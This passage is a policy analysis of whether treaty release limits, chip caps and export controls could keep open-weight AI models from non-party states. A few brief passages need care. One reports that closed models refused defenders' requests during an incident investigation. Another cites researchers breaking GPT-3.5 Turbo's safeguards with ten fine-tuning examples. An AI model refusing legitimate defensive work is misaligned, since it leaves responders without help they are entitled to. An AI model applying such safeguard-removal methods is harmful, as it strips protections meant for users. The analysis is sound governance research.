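In another proposal from MIRI researchers, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how one country could check how another uses a finished model. Inspectors would have to know about every copy, so Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and closely monitoring it. A single open release would defeat this method, so a treaty that relied on it would have to ban open release of the models it covered.

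The 2025 draft mentions open weights in an appendix on what governments could do now. Scher and colleagues recommend that the United States work with China on standards for open weights and model testing that address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This recommendation is one line in a long list, and it leaves open what should happen to a model that fails the tests.

### Five kinds of release limit

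Treaty drafters who wanted to restrict publication would have several options, and could combine them.

| Limit | Who decides | What the coalition checks | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban above a threshold | Drafters set the number and a technical body updates it | Training records or the model's size | Strong models just below the number |
| Prior testing | A regulator, using independent tests | Whether the published file is the one testers saw | Abilities the testers missed |
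| Delayed release | Drafters or a regulator set the period | Dates of first use and of publication | Theft, or an outside developer that catches up |
| Access for vetted users | The developer or a licensing agency | Who the users are and where the weights are | Leaks and distillation |
| Release to parties only | The coalition, through its membership list | How each party guards its copy | A careless party, or one that leaves |

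A ban above a compute threshold is the simplest to write, but it weakens as training methods improve. At the rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^24 within two years to keep blocking the same ability. Inspectors also cannot tell from a weights file how many operations were used in training, so they would need the developer's records. A limit on size is easier to check because inspectors can count the parameters in the file, but size is a poorer guide to ability. Distillation gets around both limits unless the rule also counts the compute used to train the teacher model.

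Testing before release is meant to measure a model's danger directly instead of relying on a proxy. Belfield describes a "release gate", at which regulators could authorize a high-risk model or ask for more tests and better safeguards. For open weights, the testers would have to attack the model the way OpenAI attacked gpt-oss. Anyone could easily check that the developer published the model that was tested by comparing the fingerprints of the two files.

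A harder problem is that testers can miss dangerous capabilities. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still in its early stages. Scher and colleagues add that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. The operator of a hosted model can respond to such a discovery, unlike the publisher of an open one. To take an invented example, if developers submitted ten dangerous models over several years and tests had a 5 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one got through would be about 40 per cent. A regulator would therefore have to reject some models that were probably safe.

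A delay withholds a model only until someone else publishes an equally capable one. If the coalition makes its developers wait twelve months and an outside developer publishes a comparable model after five, non-parties wait only five months. A delay helps less against biological weapons than against computer attacks, because vaccines and other protections take longer to prepare than software repairs. The developer also has to guard the weights during the delay. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organization RAND, roughly the level needed to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees.

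Vetted researchers could work inside a monitored data centre, where they could fine-tune and examine the model but not take it away. This would avoid Meta's mistake of sending LLaMA's weights to each approved researcher. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas on chips that run only code both sides have approved, though they doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state. This arrangement would preserve much of what safety researchers want from open weights, but it would do little for a start-up that wants to build a product on a free model.

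A limit that allows release only to parties looks most like the trade provisions of the Montreal Protocol, and would give states a direct reason to join. It is also the hardest limit to maintain. If an AI treaty had as many parties as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191, a file that all those governments could give to their companies would hardly be secret. MIRI's draft requires a departing state to give twelve months' notice and to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but inspectors could not confirm that the state had deleted every copy of a model's weights. Members could reduce this risk by sharing hosted access instead of weights.

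All these limits are easier to loosen than to tighten again. Finke expects a treaty to raise its cap on training in steps, as the parties meet agreed conditions. The parties could lower the cap for future runs if it proved too risky, but if they relaxed a release limit for even a month, the weights published in that month would stay public.

A developer outside the coalition could also make a release limit hard to defend. Under the law of treaties, a state can withdraw in narrow circumstances after an unforeseen and fundamental change. Finke thinks one likely example would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance to develop more advanced AI than the signatories. Coalition firms would have a similar complaint if they had to keep their models closed while a foreign competitor gave away a better one. A treaty could exempt models weaker than the best public one, as the American rule of January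 2025 did, but the outside developer would then in effect set the coalition's limit.

### The European Union's rules on open models

The European Union's AI Act already applies one set of rules to open models in 27 countries. Developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act waives the documentation requirement if they publish the weights and basic information about the model under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model.

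This exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations. Their developers must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. R1 falls below this threshold. K3 probably exceeds it if its training used about as much computing as the largest Chinese runs, which ChinaTalk put at 2 × 10^25 operations.

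The Act still falls well short of a release limit, because a developer does not need permission to publish a model, even above the threshold. The Commission can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but such an order would come too late for weights that are already published. According to the Act's preamble, early notice is especially valuable for open models because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after an open release.

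European lawmakers also regarded openness as a public benefit and used the exemption to give lighter duties to developers who impose the fewest restrictions. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission explained that a license does not qualify if it limits the number of users or requires a separate commercial agreement for certain uses. On that reading, neither Llama 4's license nor K3's would qualify, while the MIT License would. A coalition that wanted to keep weights from non-parties would have to reverse this incentive for openness.

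The Act also does not restrict supply to other countries. It covers developers anywhere who place a model on the European market, but a French company that met the Act's duties could post the weights for everyone. A foreign company can avoid the duties by excluding Europe, as Tencent did with HunyuanImage 3.0. Under the guidelines, the duties then fall on any company that builds the excluded model into a product and sells it in the EU. The Act therefore shows that a group of states can agree on a compute threshold and require testing of open models above it, but it is not evidence that they could agree to forbid a release.

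### Which models fit under the hardware cap

MIRI's draft would let people run published models without monitoring on hardware below the 16-chip limit. Whether a model fits on that hardware depends mainly on memory. A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the number of bits used to store each one, divided by eight.

K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen hold only 1,280 gigabytes, and K3 would need 18 for its weights alone. Scher and colleagues' definition would put a cluster of that size under monitoring. R1 takes up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter and fits on nine H100s.

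| Model | Bits per parameter | Size of weights | Share of the 1,280 GB limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 109% |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 1,050 GB | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8 | 671 GB | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | about 336 GB | 26% |

The limit no longer applies to K3 if someone compresses it to 3 bits per parameter, probably with some loss of quality. At that size, 230 gigabytes of memory remain for the text the model is processing. The limit therefore separates K3 from R1 only by a small margin, and mostly by accident, because the 16-chip threshold was chosen with training in mind.

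R1 reveals an inconsistency in the draft. Training it took about four times the maximum compute the draft permits, yet anyone who can afford nine H100s could run it unmonitored. The draft also requires inspectors to certify that a withdrawing state will be unable to deploy systems above the treaty's thresholds, but a state that had given up all its large clusters could still run R1 on the hardware it was allowed to keep.

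Newer chips make the wording of the cap important. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text from If Anyone Builds It, counted only computing speed. Nvidia's H20, designed for sale in China under American export rules, has about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. Under the earlier wording, someone could own 106 H20s without monitoring, with more than 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for several copies of K3. The 2025 draft added a memory limit to prevent covert training across many small clusters. That limit would also reduce the allowance to 13 H20s.

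Even the new wording leaves out ordinary memory. A server with 2,000 gigabytes can hold K3 and run it on standard processors, though much more slowly. That might be good enough for a small team that can wait for answers, but it would be a poor way to serve thousands of users.

### Denying chips after a release

The 16-chip cap applies only inside the coalition, where larger clusters could still run K3 lawfully under monitoring. A non-party would instead face the ban on chip sales, which mainly limits how much the state can do with a model after its release. Eighteen H100s can run one copy of K3, but a thousand copies running at once would need about 18,000. The state would also struggle to train a successor, and its existing chips would eventually fail. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of AI chips at only a few years.

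These limits would most constrain a state that started with few chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American controls. Even 100,000 could run more than 5,500 copies of K3. If smugglers could supply another country with a thousandth as many chips, or 100, it could run five copies.

Small clusters are also the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They allow up to two years to register clusters of 16 chips even inside the coalition, where the police can help. Eighteen H100s draw about 13 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. Finding them would not give the coalition grounds to attack, because the draft authorizes force only against attempts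 to build or deploy superintelligence, and K3 is not a superintelligence.

Smaller derivatives of R1 need even less hardware. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 takes up 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a single consumer graphics card. It is weaker than R1, but a chip ban could not stop a state that already has gaming computers from running it.

A non-party could also rent chips. The draft allows this inside the coalition if inspectors can check that customers are not breaking the training limits. A foreign ministry that rented a cluster to run K3 would pass, because running an existing model is permitted. The coalition could forbid such rentals, as Scher and colleagues suggest, but providers outside it could still offer them.

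The technical checks in these proposals would not help much to keep a published model from non-parties, because they are meant to distinguish training from running. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that a group can run a model but cannot join a large training run. In their example each group has 128 chips, which could hold seven copies of K3 if they were H100s. To enforce a ban on supplying non-parties, inspectors would have to find out which model a customer was running and for whom. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to detect the creation of a new AI than the dangerous use of an existing one.

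## What the cases show about when denial can hold

Chip controls can limit how much a non-party does with a published model, but they cannot prevent it from obtaining the model. The table compares the attempts at denial so far. The Montreal Protocol, in the top row, is the only clear success.

| Case | What the control denied | Who could still supply it | Whether it covered publication | What happened |
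|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | CFCs, to non-parties | Plants outside the treaty | Does not arise | The threat was enough, and parties never imposed the ban |
| American encryption controls, 1990s | Strong encryption, to foreigners | Anyone with a copy, and foreign programmers | Yes online, no in print | PGP spread abroad; most published source code was free of licensing from 2000 |
| First LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, to unapproved users | Any approved recipient | Meta planned no public release | Leaked in about a week |
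| Later Llama licenses | Military use | Anyone with a copy | No, the weights were public | Chinese arms makers adapted Llama 2 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Weights of the strongest closed models | Open-weight developers | No | Never enforced |
| Bans on DeepSeek, 2025 | Mostly its app and hosted service | Anyone with the weights | Generally no | The weights stayed available |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Hosted access, to all foreigners | Other developers, for some abilities | No | Access stopped within hours and returned after 18 days |
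| American proposals after Kimi K3, 2026 | Mainly use and hosting by Americans | Moonshot and every mirror | Not in China | The weights came out on schedule |
| China's draft export rules, 2026 | Private transfers of the largest models | Foreign developers | Probably a filing only | Not in force; some firms held back and others published |
| Tencent's HunyuanImage license | Use in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea | Any mirror | No, the weights were public | Tencent dropped such terms for Hy3 |
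| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Some hacking ability | Developers of unfiltered models | Yes, by removal before release | Still better at hacking than its predecessor |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | Chips and large training runs | Holders of existing models | No explicit rule | Not adopted |

No control in the table kept published code or weights from a state that wanted them. The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off access because Anthropic still held the weights. But these cases cannot show that a broad treaty would fail, since no government has tried a ban that covers nearly every capable developer. Several of the failures also had more than one cause, so the conditions below are based partly on the cases and partly on reasoning about how files spread.

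### Four conditions

Denial can hold only if every capable supplier restrains itself. American export law has a similar idea, called foreign availability. Under BIS's *Foreign availability described*, a national security control can count as ineffective if a country can get a comparable item from a non-American source in sufficient quantity. For model weights, one copy is sufficient. For countries outside its "controlled" group, BIS ordinarily does not count an item as available if they could get it only under a license from a state that controls it in cooperation with the United States. A foreign supplier therefore ordinarily defeats the control only if it is outside that cooperative arrangement.

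Publishing a model's weights has to count as supply. Otherwise a firm can avoid the treaty's supply limits by posting the weights, and the limits give it a reason to do so.

The limit also has to take effect before a model is released. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate can deny non-party states only models more capable than the best open-weight model released by then, and developers can anticipate the deadline and release models before it.

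Finally, running the model should require something else that the coalition can withhold, such as chips or hosting. This fallback limits the damage when one of the other conditions fails. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running K3, though far fewer can hold the model. Running a model also gets cheaper over time, so a state that cannot afford to run a published model widely today may be able to in two years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

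### How long denial lasts

When a coalition withholds a model, denial lasts until the first supplier outside the limit publishes an equivalent. If three outside suppliers need 6, 24 and 40 months to do so, denial lasts 6 months. Recruiting the fastest supplier into the coalition would extend denial to 24 months, but recruiting only the slowest would leave it at 6.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years. By these estimates, China's membership would make denial last about four times as long. But these are guesses about when a competitor would catch up, not measurements of how far open-weight models lag, and a competitor that caught up might keep its model closed.

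They also assume that the coalition stops training, which lets the outsider catch up and then move ahead. If the coalition limits only releases, its developers keep improving their closed models. The outsider eventually matches each model, but the coalition may always have a newer one to withhold.

Publication dates are uncertain, so it is more realistic to treat the time a given actor needs to get an adequate substitute as random, as Commey does. In this model, each route, such as theft, distillation or a foreign release, has a constant rate per year, and the rates of independent routes add up. If the total rate is λ, the expected wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still waiting after t years is e^(−λt).

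To apply this to publication, suppose, using invented rates, that Chinese developers would publish equivalent models at a rate of 1.5 a year and other outside developers at 0.5 a year, and that leaks from inside the coalition would add 0.25 a year.

| Routes still open | Total rate per year | Expected duration | Chance of lasting two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers, other outsiders, leaks | 2.25 | About 5 months | 1% |
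| Other outsiders and leaks | 0.75 | 16 months | 22% |
| Leaks only | 0.25 | 4 years | 61% |

Even if every developer takes part, the coalition's own security limits how long denial lasts. Commey's method also leaves out shocks that affect many developers at once. A single published training method could speed up every outside developer and end denial sooner than the table suggests. A constant rate is also unrealistic because a developer six months into a training run is closer to publishing than one that has just begun.

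If one government steals a model's weights and doesn't share them, the treaty's parties can still deny the model to other non-parties. Publishing the weights makes them available to every non-party on the same day, so the parties have more reason to worry about an open release than about a single theft.

### When exclusion brings a state in

Let V be the value of the coalition's models to a state, O the value of the best open model the state could use outside the coalition, and C the cost of complying with the treaty. If access to models is the state's only reason to join, it joins when V − O is greater than C.

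Suppose V is 100, C is 30, and each month of lag takes 4 units off the open model's value. With a lag of six months, O is 76 and the state gains 24 by joining, which is less than C, so it stays out. With a lag of 24 months, O is 4 and the gain is 96, so it joins. The break-even lag is 7.5 months. If the estimates from Scher and colleagues are treated as lags, then with these numbers the state would join if a ban included China, but not if the United States imposed one alone.

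The result depends heavily on how fast older AI models lose value. A tax office that wants to summarize letters may lose only 1 unit for each month of lag, so closing even a two-year lag would gain it 24 units, less than the 30 it would give up by joining. A military cyber command might lose far more than 4 units a month. The calculation also assumes that the state would get full access on joining and that it expects the coalition to carry out its threat.

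If the coalition's own firms publish after three months, the lag cannot exceed three months, whatever developers elsewhere do, and the state gains at most 12 by joining. A release limit therefore gives the ban on supplying non-parties its value as an incentive. The limit also raises C, because a state that joins must restrict its own developers.

A country without a frontier developer gives up few releases by accepting the limit, so its C is low. If C is only 5, a lag of just over a month is enough to attract it. A country with a strong developer gives up more and can also build its own substitute, which raises O. The threat of exclusion therefore works best on states whose membership does least to extend denial. China would need other reasons to join, such as fear of the same dangers or concessions on chips.

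Research on climate treaties points to a similar difficulty. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two groups of countries with different demand for fuel and different levels of damage. They found that threatening free-riders with an embargo stabilized an otherwise unstable agreement in some cases, but could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in others. The result depended partly on how much the groups differed.

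The outside option may include more than open models. China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization offers broad membership and development help. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes it as a bet that many states will prefer a body that requires only sovereignty to one that requires them to be "the right kind of state". If such a body supplied hosted models or servers on easy terms, O would rise even without new open-model releases.

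A coalition can respond by making membership worth more. Scher and colleagues suggest security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, with economic sanctions if those fail. Trager and others propose certifying states that meet international standards and requiring certified states to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), this could be a powerful incentive if the United States and China both adopted it. Their participation would both increase V and reduce O, provided that neither country's firms published comparable weights.

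### The case for limiting releases

The strongest reason for a limit is that a government can later release a safe model it wrongly held back, but it cannot reverse the release of a dangerous one. Even the technology companies that oppose restrictions concede in their joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, July 2026), that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

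Suppose that releasing a model openly brings 20 units of benefit a year, and that the model has a 5 per cent chance of causing 1,000 units of harm. Delaying release for a year of testing gives up 20 units and, if the tests would catch every dangerous model, avoids an expected loss of 50. If the tests would catch only half, the avoided loss falls to 25 and the delay is barely worthwhile. If the possible harm is only 100 units, delay is a mistake even with perfect tests. Irreversibility is therefore a good argument for holding back models that might do enormous damage, but not for holding back open models in general.

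Misuse in biology fits this description best. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, chief executive Dario Amodei argues that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defenses would take years to deliver. He rejects banning open weights as a category and calls models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says the tests would have to be global, with China taking part.

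Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if tests kept rivals' open models off the market. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the company as the most prominent holdout from the industry letter. Anthropic's commercial interest does not weaken the point about vaccines.

Amodei's main worry, though, is that an authoritarian government will build a model stronger than any American one, which a release limit would not prevent. He notes that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. He proposes controls on chips and distillation to counter this threat. A treaty might still limit releases so that such a government could not start from a published model, but it could not rely on that limit alone.

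Closed models can also be misused, as a defender of open weights can point out. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of both an open Llama model and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Breaking GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards took only ten training examples and less than $0.20 of fine-tuning, so secret weights alone do not make a model safe. But OpenAI could switch off the fine-tuning service or block a customer, and Meta could do neither for a downloaded Llama.

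### Whom a limit delays

A limit also gives adversaries a head start if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar one. A foreign intelligence service can steal weights, distil a hosted model or wait for a foreign release, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually cannot.

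If a model is restricted and adversaries get a substitute at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, then after a year 86 per cent of the adversaries would have one, but only 39 per cent of the defenders. With an open release at the start, everyone in both groups would have access, including the 14 per cent of adversaries and 61 per cent of defenders who would otherwise still lack it. But Commey calculates that if the model is worth five times as much to an adversary as to a defender, release at these rates adds more to the adversary's capability.

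This objection is serious for denial aimed at states, because they are among the actors most able to find substitutes, but weaker for a limit meant for criminals and amateurs, who may have no substitute until someone publishes one.

Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards gave the best result in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for chosen defenders followed by release in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These shares shift a great deal when the ranges of the assumptions change, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. They do suggest that no single rule suits every model.

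### Defense and research

The industry letter's signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their argument. According to Commey, the company first tried to use closed commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

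In that case defenders needed a model that would not refuse them and could be run privately. Publication was one way to provide it. Commey suggests two others: a vetted model that critical organisations keep on their own servers, and an emergency mode in which a provider lifts restrictions for identified responders. Both would help a large hospital or bank more than an unvetted volunteer. One incident also cannot show how often closed models refuse defenders' requests.

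In Commey's model, early access for defenders succeeds only if they finish deploying protection before the public release and before the adversary finds a substitute. If defenders deploy at a rate of 2.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95, a one-year window succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. If the rates are 0.5 and 4, the chance is 11 per cent, and even an unlimited window hardly improves it. In that case, a coalition that delays releases would gain more from paying for faster deployment of protection than from a longer delay.

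Open weights also help research by letting outsiders look for faults that a company missed or preferred not to report. But Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* points out that external audits and published reports can provide some of the same scrutiny. It recommends deciding model by model and giving only vetted researchers access to the riskiest models. That would miss unplanned discoveries by people who would never have applied for access. Özcan and colleagues also propose tiers of openness, but find that developers and governments share no standard for deciding when to release an advanced model. Parties would have to agree on a standard before they could enforce a limit.

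### Competition and national autonomy

The signatories also argue that open weights let many firms compete in models, chips, cloud services and applications. A release limit would leave customers dependent on a few closed providers, whose failures could affect everyone at once. The argument is sound, although many signatories would profit from openness. A high threshold would preserve much of this competition, because most businesses do not need a frontier model. The limit would still reduce competition at the frontier, and parties might have to regulate prices or guarantee access to hosted models.

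Gomes makes the strongest case for national autonomy. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the graphics chips that AI needs, so for most governments a downloaded model is the nearest thing to having their own. Gomes warns that if a restriction leaves them no supervised alternative, demand will move to smugglers, offshore providers and hidden use. In one survey Gomes cites, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey is weak evidence about how states behave, but chip smuggling shows the same pattern.

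A coalition could respond with cheap hosted access and help in running smaller open models. It could not offer the same independence, because whoever runs a hosted model can switch it off, as Canada learned in June 2026. The weights that protect a state from an arbitrary American order also let it ignore the coalition's threat of exclusion, so a treaty's aims conflict. Gomes would allow wide distribution of weights and put verification into the chips that run them. Existing chips would stay outside that system for years, so the system offers little protection against a model published now.

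### Whether restraint hands users to other suppliers

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that shutting down American open-weight development would not slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese models. This argument is close to decisive against restraint by the United States alone. In the duration model, withholding an American model achieves nothing once a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent, and the United States also loses influence over standards and security.

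If Chinese developers accepted the same limit, most users would have no comparable open model to move to. The risk of losing users is therefore a reason for the United States to act jointly with China rather than first. It is unclear whether China would agree. Webster notes that Chinese policy has long insisted on both development and security while recognising that they can conflict. The United States could prepare a limit that takes effect only when China's does, so that it doesn't lose users in the meantime.

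### Who gains by defecting

Within a coalition, the developer that is behind usually has the most to gain from breaking a release limit. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) quotes the law professor Chinmayi Sharma, who says an open release can be particularly useful to a company trying to "catch or displace an incumbent". Suppose a leader earns 20 a year from its closed model and a weaker rival earns 2. If both published and each then earned 7, the rival would gain 5 and the leader would lose 13. Commey adds that the publisher may not bear the harm from any misuse, since it falls on other people.

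Cloud and chip companies gain too, because free models increase demand for their products, and they have already influenced policy. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that, after the industry objected, the administration backed off measures it had considered against Chinese open models, at least for the time being, and turned to making American models more competitive. Companies can also support both sides. OpenAI signed the industry letter, but the Times reported that it was privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

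A government may defect to help its developers, by granting them exemptions or failing to investigate a leak that benefits them. It might also want the influence it gains when other countries build on its models. For a small party with one ambitious company, that influence could be worth more than continued access to the coalition's models.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that an AI agreement is most stable when the first state to defect gains the least by defecting. Fast detection helps in a race to train models, because the other side can resume training before the defector gets far ahead. When a party publishes a model, the others can detect it immediately, but too late to keep the model from non-parties. They can publish their own models in reply, which takes away some of the defector's customers but gives non-parties still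 more models.

The penalty therefore has to come from something the coalition still controls, such as future models, chips, cloud contracts or access to its markets, and developers have to expect it before they publish. Such a penalty would deter a small party that depends on the others for all of these. The United States and China would have much less to fear from it, and releases by their developers would do the most to end denial.
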